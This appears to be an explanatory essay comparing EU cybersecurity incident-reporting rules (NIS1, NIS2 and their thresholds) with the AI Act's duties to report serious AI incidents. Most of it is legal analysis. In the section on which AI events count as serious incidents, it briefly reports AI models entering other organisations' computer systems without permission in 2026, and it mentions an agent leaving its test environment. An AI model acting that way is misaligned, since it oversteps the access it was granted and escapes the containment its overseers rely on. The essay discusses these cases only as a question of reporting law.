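# What Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Law Teaches About Mandatory Reporting of Serious AI Incidents

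## What incident reporting laws are for, and the two EU regimes

An incident reporting law requires an organisation to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with a system it runs or sells. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have worked under such laws for decades. The European Union extended the duty to operators of energy, transport, health and other essential services in 2018, under its first general cybersecurity law. In August 2025, the EU's AI Act began requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

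The AI duties are new, and there is hardly any public evidence yet on how well they work. The cybersecurity duties have been in use for eight years, and the EU has already replaced one set of rules that it judged inadequate. That experience is a good place to start when assessing whether AI incident reporting will work. The comparison has limits, because an organisation that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, while a company that reports an AI incident usually made the system that caused the harm.

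An incident report typically identifies the organisation, describes what happened and when, estimates the effects and sets out the response so far. It usually goes to the authority in confidence. An organisation that fails to file one breaks the law even if it handled the incident well.

### Four purposes, and why they conflict

A report can warn others who face the same danger. A criminal group that enters one electricity company through a flaw in widely used software can enter others the same way, unless someone warns them in time. A report can also bring help to the victim. European cyber reports often go to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a national team of technicians who assist organisations under attack. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, current law requires the CSIRT or the regulator to send the reporting organisation initial feedback within 24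 hours where possible.

Reports also support accountability by letting a regulator check whether the organisation had taken the precautions the law requires. A large collection of reports can show patterns across incidents, such as which kinds of failure are becoming more common. ENISA publishes anonymised, aggregated figures from incident reports to help identify these patterns.

It is hard to design one law for all these purposes because each calls for a different kind of report. In September 2020, ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, struck a hospital in Düsseldorf. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) recounts that a patient who needed urgent care died after being diverted to another hospital nearby. Suppose a hospital in a similar position must file a report. To warn other hospitals, it should report within hours whatever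 its staff know about how the attackers got in, even if half of that later proves wrong. To get help, it must be just as quick and also frank, because the technicians need to know, for example, that a known flaw went unrepaired for four months. The hospital's lawyers will want to withhold that admission if the same report goes to a regulator with the power to fine. The regulator would rather have a complete and checked account, which takes weeks. A statistician doesn't much care about speed or names but wants a great many reports on an identical form, including reports from hospitals where the attack failed. But if every failed attack produces a report, the officer on duty may miss one that needs action that night.

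The European Commission raises that last worry about AI in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems. The Commission describes the restriction to serious incidents as a filter and argues that, without it, authorities would receive a flow of information that requires no action from them.

The same draft sets out four official objectives for AI reporting: early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures by authorities, and transparency that builds public trust. Accountability is also on the cybersecurity list. Early warning matches that list only in part, because the Commission means a warning to the authorities, who can then spot harmful patterns, and does not mention warning other AI companies. The draft does not include help for the reporting organisation, which makes sense because the company that files the report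 is rarely the injured party. But this removes one of the better reasons to file, since a hospital that reports an attack may get technical assistance, while an AI company that reports an incident mostly gets scrutiny.

The Commission has tried to soften this a little. Under its reporting template for general-purpose models, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. That protection is much weaker than a promise not to use the report in an investigation.

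### NIS1 and the case for replacing it

The EU adopted its first general cybersecurity law, Directive (EU) 2016/1148, in July 2016. It is called the NIS Directive, for "network and information systems", or NIS1 now that it has a successor. A directive binds governments, so each member state must write its own national law to reach the directive's goals, a step called transposition, and companies must then comply with that national law.

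Incident reporting was one part of the directive, which Schmitz-Berndt and Cole (2023) break down into five main measures. Every member state had to adopt a national cybersecurity strategy. It also had to designate a competent authority to supervise companies, a single point of contact for other countries, and at least one CSIRT. Two new European bodies linked the national ones, a Cooperation Group for policy and a network of CSIRTs for technical work. The fifth measure placed security and notification duties on companies.

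Those duties fell on two groups, operators of essential services and digital service providers. The operators worked in seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. An operator had to report only if its national government had identified it as essential, and that government also set the thresholds and procedures for reporting. Digital service providers, meaning online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies, did not have to be identified first. They followed uniform rules across the EU, but supervisors could act against them only after receiving evidence that they had broken the rules.

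National discretion led to uneven coverage. The European Commission evaluated the directive and found that, by 2020, one member state had left out major hospitals while another of similar population had included almost all of its hospitals. Five member states had identified one health operator or none. At least eight had identified no operator in road transport, and at least four had identified none in rail. The directive also allowed governments to add further kinds of organisation, and 11 of the 27 did so for a few specific services, such as data centres and heat producers.

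Even among operators the law covered, duties varied by country. Some governments wrote security rules in very general terms, while others specified details such as a minimum password length. Reporting rules also differed considerably on which incidents to report, when and how, so an outage could require a report in one country but not in another. This was particularly bad for learning, because nobody could tell from the totals alone whether a country with few reports had few incidents, a high reporting threshold or a short list of covered operators.

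Supervision was also weak. Many authorities rarely used their powers to demand documents and evidence, and the Commission found that penalties were "almost never applied". Authorities' funding and staffing varied greatly. Member states did not systematically share information with each other, and authorities within a single state sometimes failed to share it too.

The Commission published these findings alongside its own proposal for a new law, so it had a motive to emphasize failures. I still give the coverage figures a lot of weight because they come from lists that governments submitted.

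The findings on supervision are less firm. They draw on country visits in 2019 and 2020, when the Commission interviewed 154 public and private organisations and 117 authorities. The evaluation also credits NIS1 with achievements, including a change of mindset in many member states and regular contact between national authorities that had been reluctant to discuss security with each other.

### NIS2

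The *NIS 2 Directive* (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) repealed NIS1 and removed much of the national discretion. Recital 7, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives the reason as "wide divergences among Member States" in the choice of operators. NIS2 instead automatically covers medium-sized and larger organisations in its listed sectors, and it lists more sectors than NIS1 did. It divides these organisations into "essential" and "important" entities, both of which must report.

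Organisations covered by NIS2 must report significant incidents, broadly those with a serious effect on the services they provide. Springlex's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022) requires the organisation to notify its CSIRT or, where applicable, its competent authority, without undue delay. Where appropriate, it must also tell the customers whom the incident is likely to affect, so they don't have to wait for an official to pass on the warning. NIS2 also fixed deadlines, beginning with an early warning within 24 hours, and introduced a duty for the CSIRT or authority to send feedback to the reporting organisation.

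NIS2 is still a directive, however, so it depends on 27 national laws. Member states had until October 2024 to pass them, and many were late. For a time, companies in different countries again worked under different rules, which was the problem NIS2 was supposed to end. The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in November 2025, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes as still under negotiation.

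### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, needs no transposition because a regulation applies directly in every member state. It contains two reporting duties, one for AI models and one for AI systems. A model is the trained component that produces text, predictions or decisions. A system is a product built around a model, such as a tool that ranks job applications. Both duties require the provider, the company that develops the model or system and places it on the market, to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by a list of harms.

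Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The article does not set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain.

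Most of the practical detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission added a reporting form in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the form's fields follow the information signatories supply under the Code.

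The Code is not law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they grant no presumption of conformity. With that presumption, a company that followed the Code would count as compliant until somebody showed otherwise. Without it, a signatory has only a recognised way to make its case to the AI Office. A provider that refuses to sign owes the same reports under Article 55 and has to show by other means that it complies. But it has not promised to meet the Code's specific deadlines, and the Act itself requires only that it report "without undue delay".

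Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, of the member state where the incident occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it. This automatic notification is a real difference, at least on paper, from NIS1, under which information often stayed within one country.

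Under the 2026 amendments, when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the provider now reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority. The same rule applies to high-risk systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A model developer that sells a recruitment tool built on its own model would therefore report to the AI Office under both articles. Some systems built on a company's own model remain under national supervision, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

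### When the duties apply

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. For the first year, the AI Office could receive reports but could not enforce the duty to send them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

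The date for high-risk systems is less clear. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, on monitoring after a product reaches the market, and the Omnibus did not change that chapter's starting date.

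Informed readers disagree about when Article 73 applies. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, treats the article as postponed along with everything else, to December 2027 and August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products under Section A of Annex I, and describes the Omnibus as bringing it forward.

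The central bank is probably right in practice, although the wording of Article 113, which sets the starting dates, gives Digital Policy Alert's reading some support. The rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so until they apply it is unclear whom Article 73 could bind. The European Union also rewrote Article 111, a transitional provision, so that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a recruitment tool on sale in December 2026 therefore very likely has no duty to report under Article 73 yet. The Commission could settle the matter in its final guidance on Article 73, which it had still not published when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timeline in July 2026. Article 55 is the only one of the two AI reporting duties that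 clearly binds anyone for now.

| Regime | Reporter | Recipient | Trigger | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (NIS2) | Essential and important entities, mostly medium-sized or larger | National CSIRT or competent authority | Significant incident | Directive (EU) 2022/2555, Article 23, through national law |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, Article 55(1)(c) |
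| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority; AI Office in some cases | Serious incident | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, Article 73, with Article 75(1a) |

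## How cybersecurity law decides which incidents must be reported

A reporting threshold is the legal test for which incidents an organisation must report. EU cybersecurity law has gone through three generations of threshold since 2016. Suppose a cloud service, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet, goes down completely for 10 hours, and 400,000 users in the EU lose access. Whether the company had to report the outage to an authority depends heavily on the year it happened.

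### NIS1: three factors and no figures

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016), or NIS1, required operators of essential services to report incidents with "a significant impact on the continuity" of those services. Under Article 14(4), significance depended on the number of users affected, the incident's duration, and the size of the area affected, but the article set no numerical threshold for any of these factors.

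Cloud companies came under a separate article, so the nearest equivalent here is an electricity distributor that leaves 400,000 customers without power for 10 hours. Article 14(4) required the distributor to consider the number of customers, the duration and the region affected, but didn't specify when these amounted to a significant impact. The distributor had to consult national law, which often didn't specify this either.

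Schmitz-Berndt (2023), in *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive*, describes how governments specified which incidents must be reported. In Luxembourg, the regulator set criteria for each sector after a public consultation. In Denmark, each sector wrote its own definition. Most member states offered no further guidance. In 2018, national authorities agreed on non-binding joint guidelines, which added factors such as the operator's market share and whether customers could turn to another supplier. Schmitz-Berndt judges these guidelines too general for a company to rely on.

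NIS1 did set one limit for the whole EU. It defined an incident as an event with an "actual adverse effect" on the security of a system, and required operators to report one only if it also affected the continuity of their service. If attackers spent a month inside the distributor's control system and staff removed them before anyone lost power, the directive did not require a report. National law could require more, as it did in France and Germany.

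### The 2018 regulation: 5 million user-hours

For cloud services, search engines and online marketplaces, NIS1 had a longer list of factors. The European Parliament and Council added the extent of the disruption and the effect on economic and social activity. Because the rules for these companies were uniform across the EU, the Commission supplied the figures itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/151* (2018), a company had to report an incident if at least one of these things happened:

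- The service was unavailable for more than 5 million user-hours, where one user-hour means one user in the EU without the service for 60 minutes.
- The incident compromised the integrity, authenticity or confidentiality of data or services for more than 100,000 users in the EU.
- The incident created a risk to public safety, public security or life.
- At least one user in the EU suffered material damage of more than €1 million.

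The example outage totals 400,000 × 10, or 4 million user-hours, which is below the threshold in the first test. It would have reached the threshold after 12.5 hours. An outage at a service with 5 million users would have reached it after one hour, and one at a service with 10,000 users after almost 21 days. The example outage could still have met one of the last two tests, for example if a hospital's emergency department depended on the service or if one large customer lost more than €1 million.

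The figure of 400,000 also depends on how the company counts users. The regulation let a company estimate either the number of customers with a contract or the number of people who had used the service, based on past traffic. If the 400,000 users all work for 200 corporate customers, a company that counts contracts would measure the same outage at 2,000 user-hours, far below the limit.

Recital 10 described the four tests as "non-exhaustive", so a company that met none of them could not be certain that it had no duty to report. In practice, though, a company had a good argument for staying silent about our outage. The regulation remained in effect until 6 November 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Implementing regulation 2018/151*.

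### What national discretion did to the counts

With each government setting its own threshold for essential operators, the number of reports varied enormously. Schmitz-Berndt collected the available figures:

| Source | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU-wide annual summary | 2019 round | 432 |
| Germany | June 2019 to May 2020 | 419 |
| France | 2020 | 2,287 |
| Belgium | 2020 | 7,433 |
| Hungary | 2018 | 900 |
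| Lithuania | 2018 | 10,000 |
| Luxembourg | Up to December 2021 | 0 |

Germany alone listed almost as many incidents in a year as the first EU-wide summary did for all member states, and France received more than five times as many. The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be used to calculate a country's share of the EU total. The highest counts are also the least reliable measure of mandatory reporting. Belgium's count includes requests for advice and early warnings from partner organisations, and Schmitz-Berndt could not establish how many of the Hungarian or Lithuanian reports were mandatory.

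France and Germany also required reports of incidents that might have had a serious impact, which partly explains their figures. French operators had to report incidents that "have or are likely to have" a significant impact on their services. German law covered significant incidents that could lead to the failure or material impairment of critical infrastructure, even if they had not.

The attackers inside the electricity distributor cut off no customer's power, so the number of affected users and the duration of the disruption are both zero, and a test based on actual disruption would not require a report. The French and German tests depend on what the attackers could have done from inside the control system, which might include blacking out a city. Organisations stop many attacks before service fails, so these tests cover many incidents that the minimum EU rule left out.

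In its notes on the law, the German legislature gives malware, software vulnerabilities and even repelled attacks as examples of reportable incidents. It excludes everyday spam, common malware that ordinary antivirus software detects, and routine technical defects. An incident may count as significant if the operator needs extra staff or outside help to deal with it. The legislature also advises operators to consider whether a report could give others a timely warning.

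But the wording of the law can't fully explain the number of reports. France and Germany had similar rules, yet France recorded more than five times as many reports despite its smaller population. Schmitz-Berndt considers both totals low for countries of their size with such broad rules. Some of the gap probably comes from how each authority counts reports, and some from operators that didn't report when required.

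The table shows zero reported incidents for Luxembourg, even though many international digital companies, including several parts of Amazon, have their main EU establishment there and were therefore under Luxembourg's supervision for services across the EU. Either none of them had an incident above the 2018 thresholds in three and a half years, or some did and failed to report it. The first would mean the Commission had set the thresholds too high to be of much use.

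Many national authorities thought thresholds were too high. When the European Commission reviewed NIS1 in 2020, a significant number of them called for common thresholds because "hardly any incident in the past two years" had reached an existing one. Schmitz-Berndt takes that remark from a study that supported the review. The Commission also surveyed 46 authorities, 49 essential operators and nine digital companies that summer, and its summary lists high notification thresholds among the points needing improvement.

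Companies mostly complained about differences between countries' reporting rules. The European Commission's *Summary Report on the open public consultation* (2021) covers 206 responses, of which 125 came from trade associations or companies covered by NIS1 and only 14 from national authorities and CSIRTs. Of all respondents, 39.8% agreed that different thresholds and deadlines put an unnecessary burden on essential operators. When asked whether operators across the EU faced sufficiently similar reporting rules, 31.6% disagreed and 39.8% didn't know, so only a minority can have agreed.

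The summary's phrase "most respondents agreed" overstates the result, since only 39.8% complained of a burden. The direction of the result is still clear, and it fits the written comments, in which respondents described finding the right authority and the right information during an incident as a heavy burden.

There was agreement on setting common thresholds, but not on lowering them. The companies that already had to report were "overwhelmingly against" any broadening of the duty. The authorities wanted more reports and the companies wanted fewer sets of rules, so a single EU threshold could satisfy both only as long as its level was left open.

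### NIS2: incidents "capable of causing" harm

The Commission's 2020 proposal for NIS2 lowered the reporting threshold in two ways. It required reports of incidents that could cause serious harm, much as France and Germany already did. It also required reports of significant cyber threats, meaning dangers that could have led to a significant incident.

The European Parliament opposed both changes. Bart Groothuis, who led the Parliament's work on the law, warned that a medium-sized or large company might face tens or even hundreds of significant threats a day. He also feared that worries about liability would discourage security staff from looking for threats. The Parliament wanted reporting to be mandatory only where harm had occurred, and voluntary for near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

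The member states, negotiating in the Council, kept potential harm in the mandatory duty and dropped cyber threats. Their version largely prevailed. Under Article 23(3), which Springlex reproduces, an incident is significant in either of two cases:

- It has severely disrupted the organisation's services or led to a financial loss, or it is "capable of causing" either.
- It has affected or is capable of affecting other people or organisations by causing considerable material or non-material damage.

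The electricity distributor now very likely has to report the attackers in its control system. Their presence is an incident because they have compromised the system, and they are capable of causing severe disruption. A fraudulent email that an employee deletes unopened has not compromised anything, so reporting it is still voluntary.

This wording has no figures either. The factors from NIS1 now appear only in recital 101, which names the duration of an incident and the number of affected customers as indicators of severity. Under the recital, organisations should also consider how important the affected system is, what vulnerability the attackers are exploiting, and their own experience with similar incidents. During the negotiations, a commenter in Council of the European Union papers asked for clarification of "significant", "potential", "substantial" and "considerable", because the words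 seemed to "obfuscate the threshold". The final text replaced "potential" with "capable", which is not much clearer.

Schmitz-Berndt argues that the new wording still makes the decision easier, because an organisation no longer has to establish whether harm has occurred. Attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, showed how difficult that can be. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for four critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting around the world. Under the EU's data protection law, a company must report a breach of personal data unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. German data protection authorities agreed that a company should report if attackers had got in. Two of them also required reports from companies that had only been slow to install the fixes. The Bavarian authority set the cut-off at 9 March. Authorities can therefore reach different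 answers on the same facts even when the test appears to depend on actual harm.

The argument for requiring reports without proof of harm is persuasive for break-ins, because the victim often can't tell for weeks what the attackers took. But the company must then estimate what harm the incident could cause, which involves a different kind of guesswork.

Schmitz-Berndt extends the point to honeypots, decoy systems that companies set up to attract attackers and study their methods. A break-in to a honeypot does no damage, but a report could help other organisations that face the same attackers. That is a good reason to share the information, but it probably doesn't create a legal duty to report. Under Article 23(3), that duty depends on what the incident itself is capable of causing, and an attacker confined to an isolated decoy can't disrupt much.

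### The 2024 regulation: new figures for digital companies

NIS2 required the Commission to specify the reporting threshold by 17 October 2024 for certain digital businesses, including cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. The Commission may write similar rules for hospitals, power companies and most others, but does not have to. Without such rules, those organisations depend on the general wording of Article 23(3) and whatever their national law adds.

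*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets some tests for all the businesses it covers and others for particular services. Its list of tests is exhaustive, unlike the 2018 list, but national governments may still set stricter rules under NIS2.

The financial test covers an incident that has caused or could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. The percentage therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €10 million. Losses include overtime, compensation to customers, lost revenue and the cost of lawyers and investigators, but not fines, insurance premiums or later security improvements.

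A successful, unauthorised break-in must be reported if it is suspected to be malicious and could cause severe operational disruption. Recital 39 gives the example of an attacker who takes up a position inside a network to disrupt services later. An incident must also be reported if it has caused or could cause a death, considerable damage to someone's health, or the theft of trade secrets.

A company must treat smaller incidents as one significant incident if two or more happen within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the financial test. Suppose a faulty update takes a large company's service down for 20 minutes in March and again in June, costing the company €300,000 each time. If neither outage meets any other test, neither is reportable by itself. But together they cost €600,000, so the company must report them.

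A cloud company must also report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, no matter how many users are affected. If the service is only partly available, for example because it is unusually slow or lacks some functions, the company must report if this affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller, for more than an hour.

The 10-hour outage that fell a million user-hours short of the 2018 threshold is therefore reportable under the 2024 test. Such an outage now becomes reportable after 30 minutes instead of 12.5 hours. The company would also have to report if only 25,000 of its 400,000 users had trouble for a little over an hour. That is roughly 25,000 user-hours, about half a percent of the old limit.

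| Rule | Applies to | Relevant test | 400,000 users, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS1, Article 14(4) | Operators of essential services | Users, duration and area, without figures | Depends on national law (for an operator with an equivalent outage) |
| Regulation 2018/151 | Digital service providers | More than 5 million user-hours | Below the outage test, at 4 million |
| NIS2, Article 23(3) | Essential and important entities | Severe disruption, actual or possible | Very likely reportable, but a matter of judgement |
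| Regulation 2024/2690 | Listed digital businesses | Complete outage of more than 30 minutes | Reportable |

### The over-reporting objection

The digital industry had argued for years that low thresholds would produce too many reports. In *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE objected to almost every test in the Commission's first draft of the 2024 regulation. It argued that companies and national response teams would have to divert staff from major incidents and would suffer "reporting fatigue". It proposed that an incident should be reportable only if it met at least two criteria.

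DIGITALEUROPE particularly disliked the phrase "capable of". In the first 24 hours, a response team can't completely rule out a financial loss, so a cautious company would report nearly everything. The association preferred to count only actual losses, and suggested replacing "capable of" with "is likely to". It also pointed out that the draft required a report after a 10-minute cloud outage, when the previous threshold had been 5 million user-hours.

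In comments on the draft, members of the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a Brussels-based association, estimate that the 10-minute test would lead to about 500 reports per company each year (ECSO, 2024). They give no calculation, but they explain that the estimate depends partly on the meaning of "cloud service", because a large provider runs many small components and one or another of them fails quite often.

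The Commission changed several of the tests before it adopted the regulation:

| Test | June 2024 draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | €100,000 or 5% of turnover | €500,000 or 5% of turnover |
| Complete cloud outage | More than 10 minutes | More than 30 minutes |
| Malicious access | Any successful access | Only if capable of causing severe operational disruption |
| Recurring incidents | Same apparent cause, twice in six months | The same, and only if they jointly meet the financial test |
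| Reputational damage | Reportable, with media coverage as one sign | Removed |

The new figures of €500,000 and 30 minutes are exactly what ECSO's members had asked for. The estimate of 500 reports therefore applies to a rule that never took effect, and it is not evidence against the current regulation. Recital 38 of the final text also partly clarifies the meaning of "service" by treating the loss of a single function, such as chat, as limited availability rather than a complete outage.

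Some of the objection still stands. The Commission kept "capable of" and did not require a second criterion. It also kept a test that covers apparently malicious compromises of data, with no minimum number of users. Read literally, that test probably still covers the case DIGITALEUROPE had warned about, in which a criminal gets into a social network account by guessing the password, which happens constantly and is easy to fix.

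Before the draft appeared, Schmitz-Berndt had answered the general objection that reports of incidents without harm prevent authorities from handling the serious ones. The article argues that no one had produced evidence of this. Germany already required such reports and received 419 in a year, about eight a week. France received about 44 a week. Failed phishing attempts, which number in the millions, do not count as incidents because they do not compromise anything.

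Germany's figures are good evidence against the claim that a potential-harm test must overwhelm authorities. They are less convincing about the 2024 regulation, because they come from operators of critical infrastructure under a rule with sensible exclusions and don't show how many reports a 30-minute limit for every cloud service would produce. The count may also be low because operators ignored the rule.

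Schmitz-Berndt expects the larger strain to come from the number of organisations that NIS2 covers, which estimates put at seven to 40 times the number under NIS1. If Germany's total grew in proportion, it would reach between 2,900 and 16,800 reports a year with no change in the threshold. Many of the new organisations are smaller and would probably report less often, so the upper figure is likely too high. Because NIS2 covers more organisations, a sharp rise in national counts would not prove that the new threshold causes over-reporting unless the figures separated organisations that already had to report from those that NIS2 added.

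### Choosing between figures and judgement

Numeric tests suit outages because a company can measure how long its service was down and a regulator can check the measurement. But they work only if the threshold is set well, and the EU has tried two very different ones. Five million user-hours was probably too high, given what the authorities reported in 2020, and thirty minutes of downtime may turn out to be too low for minor services with few customers.

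A numerical threshold also doesn't reflect who the users are. If 10,000 hospital staff lost their patient records for two weeks, the total would be 3.36 million user-hours, which is below the 2018 limit, but an outage that kept five million people from using a search engine for slightly over an hour would exceed it. This is why the 2018 regulation needed its separate test for risks to life.

ECSO's *NIS2 Implementation Workshop*, a summary of industry views from before the draft regulation, compares three approaches to reporting thresholds. Fixed thresholds are simple but suit some sectors badly. Thresholds that vary by sector fit better, but they make reports harder to compare and burden companies that offer several kinds of service. Having no thresholds lets each company follow its own methods, but risks "excessive or limited reporting".

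NIS1 came close to that last option for essential operators in many countries, and the counts reflect this. Yet in the Commission's 2020 survey, 63% of authorities and the same share of essential operators considered the directive's concepts clear enough, although "significant" impact was among the less clear ones, according to the summary. Companies in different countries can each be sure what "significant" means and still disagree. Qualitative tests are therefore a poor basis for comparing countries, even where each organisation applies its own reading consistently.

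The case for a potential-harm test is strongest for break-ins. A test based on affected users and hours of disruption cannot be met until the attackers use their access, and by then a warning is of little use to the next victim. The German experience suggests that a potential-harm test can work without overwhelming authorities with reports if the law also explains what to leave out. The 2024 regulation similarly limits malicious access to cases that could cause severe disruption, and gives an example.

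On this evidence, the best design uses numerical thresholds for outages, judges intrusions by their potential harm, and has a separate test for danger to life. The rules for digital companies now roughly follow this design. A hospital or power company has only NIS2's general wording unless its government has added to it, and its staff must decide within hours of finding an intruder how much damage the intruder could have done.

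## Which AI events count as serious incidents

Under NIS2, a power company must report an intruder who has done no damage yet if the intruder could cause severe disruption. The AI Act's test depends on harm that has already happened. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
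- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition applies to general-purpose models under Article 55 as well as to high-risk systems under Article 73. On several occasions in 2026, AI models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. It is doubtful whether those intrusions led to any of the harms the definition lists. Whether the AI companies had to report them depends on how broadly the definition is read and on whether Article 55 covers unreleased models.

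### What each element means

The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, issued in September 2025 and open for comment until 7 November that year, is the most detailed official reading of the definition. Its fourth paragraph expressly excludes general-purpose models. Because the definition is the same for those models, a company like OpenAI can treat the draft as a clue to what it means, but cannot rely on it.

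Guidance was needed because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained widely about this.

The Act does not define "incident". The Commission's draft describes a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It doesn't strictly separate incidents from malfunctions, and its examples of the two include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. Even a chatbot that goes offline for an hour has therefore had an incident, so whether an event counts as serious depends almost entirely on the list of harms.

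The definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. This difference matters less for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

The incident must also have caused the harm. Under the Commission's draft, this means that the harm would not have occurred in the form it took without the incident. A likely causal link is enough, and it can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, software misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then interviews only the remaining applicants.

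The draft treats a system as causing harm only if people used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. This rule suits a product with a buyer and a manual better than a research model under test. Still, it probably wouldn't exclude an agent that leaves its test environment, because the system, not the user, behaved unexpectedly.

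### The four harms

Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, the temporary loss of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. If a chatbot persuaded a diabetic user to stop taking insulin and the user was hospitalized, the developer would very likely have to report a serious incident. The definition works reasonably well for cases like this, where there is a victim and a medical record.

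The test for critical infrastructure is much harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include a disabled power substation that would take years to replace and the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct.

Suppose an AI system for balancing an electricity grid fails, and 400,000 customers lose power for 10 hours. The distributor very likely has to report the blackout under NIS2. Under the draft, an incident that an organisation has reported under NIS2 because it severely disrupted services should also count as serious under the AI Act if an AI system caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. Here the power came back, so the disruption was reversible and the AI provider has no duty to report it under this heading. The provider would have to report if somebody died because a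 ventilator stopped, or if the failure destroyed equipment that takes years to replace.

The Act uses the word "serious" for the other harms but not for infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission interprets the Act as requiring seriousness there too, and would require a report only where an infringement significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. Its examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. A report would presumably not be required if a tool wrongly rejected one applicant.

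The Commission argues that the wording must be read narrowly because the reporting duty applies only to serious incidents. This is sensible policy, but the reasoning is somewhat circular, because Article 3(49) itself defines "serious incident". A court could decide that the legislators left out a limiting word on purpose, in which case far more discrimination cases would be reportable.

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of repair is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A machine that cost €200,000, for example, would have to be out of use and cost more than €10,000 to repair. Other factors include the property's cultural value, whether the owner can restore it, and knock-on effects on nearby operations. The draft does not explain how to apply these criteria to a computer network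 that an intruder has entered but left running.

Environmental harm is the least relevant category for the 2026 cases. The draft's criteria, borrowed from EU environmental law, are how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

The draft allows for some uncertainty about a harm's cause and permanence. A provider should file an initial report if it cannot yet tell whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible, and it need not prove that its system caused the disruption. These allowances do not cover an event that could have caused harm but did not.

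*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article from the months before the Act became law, asked how the threshold for "serious" could be assessed uniformly. The draft answers this only partly, since it gives a percentage for damaged property but no number of people for an infringement "on a large scale". Under NIS1, companies and authorities each filled such gaps for themselves, and did so inconsistently.

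### What the Code of Practice adds

For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice adds a category, serious cybersecurity breaches, that does not appear in Article 3(49). *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists these breaches among the events signatories must report, alongside disruptions, deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each category has its own deadline.

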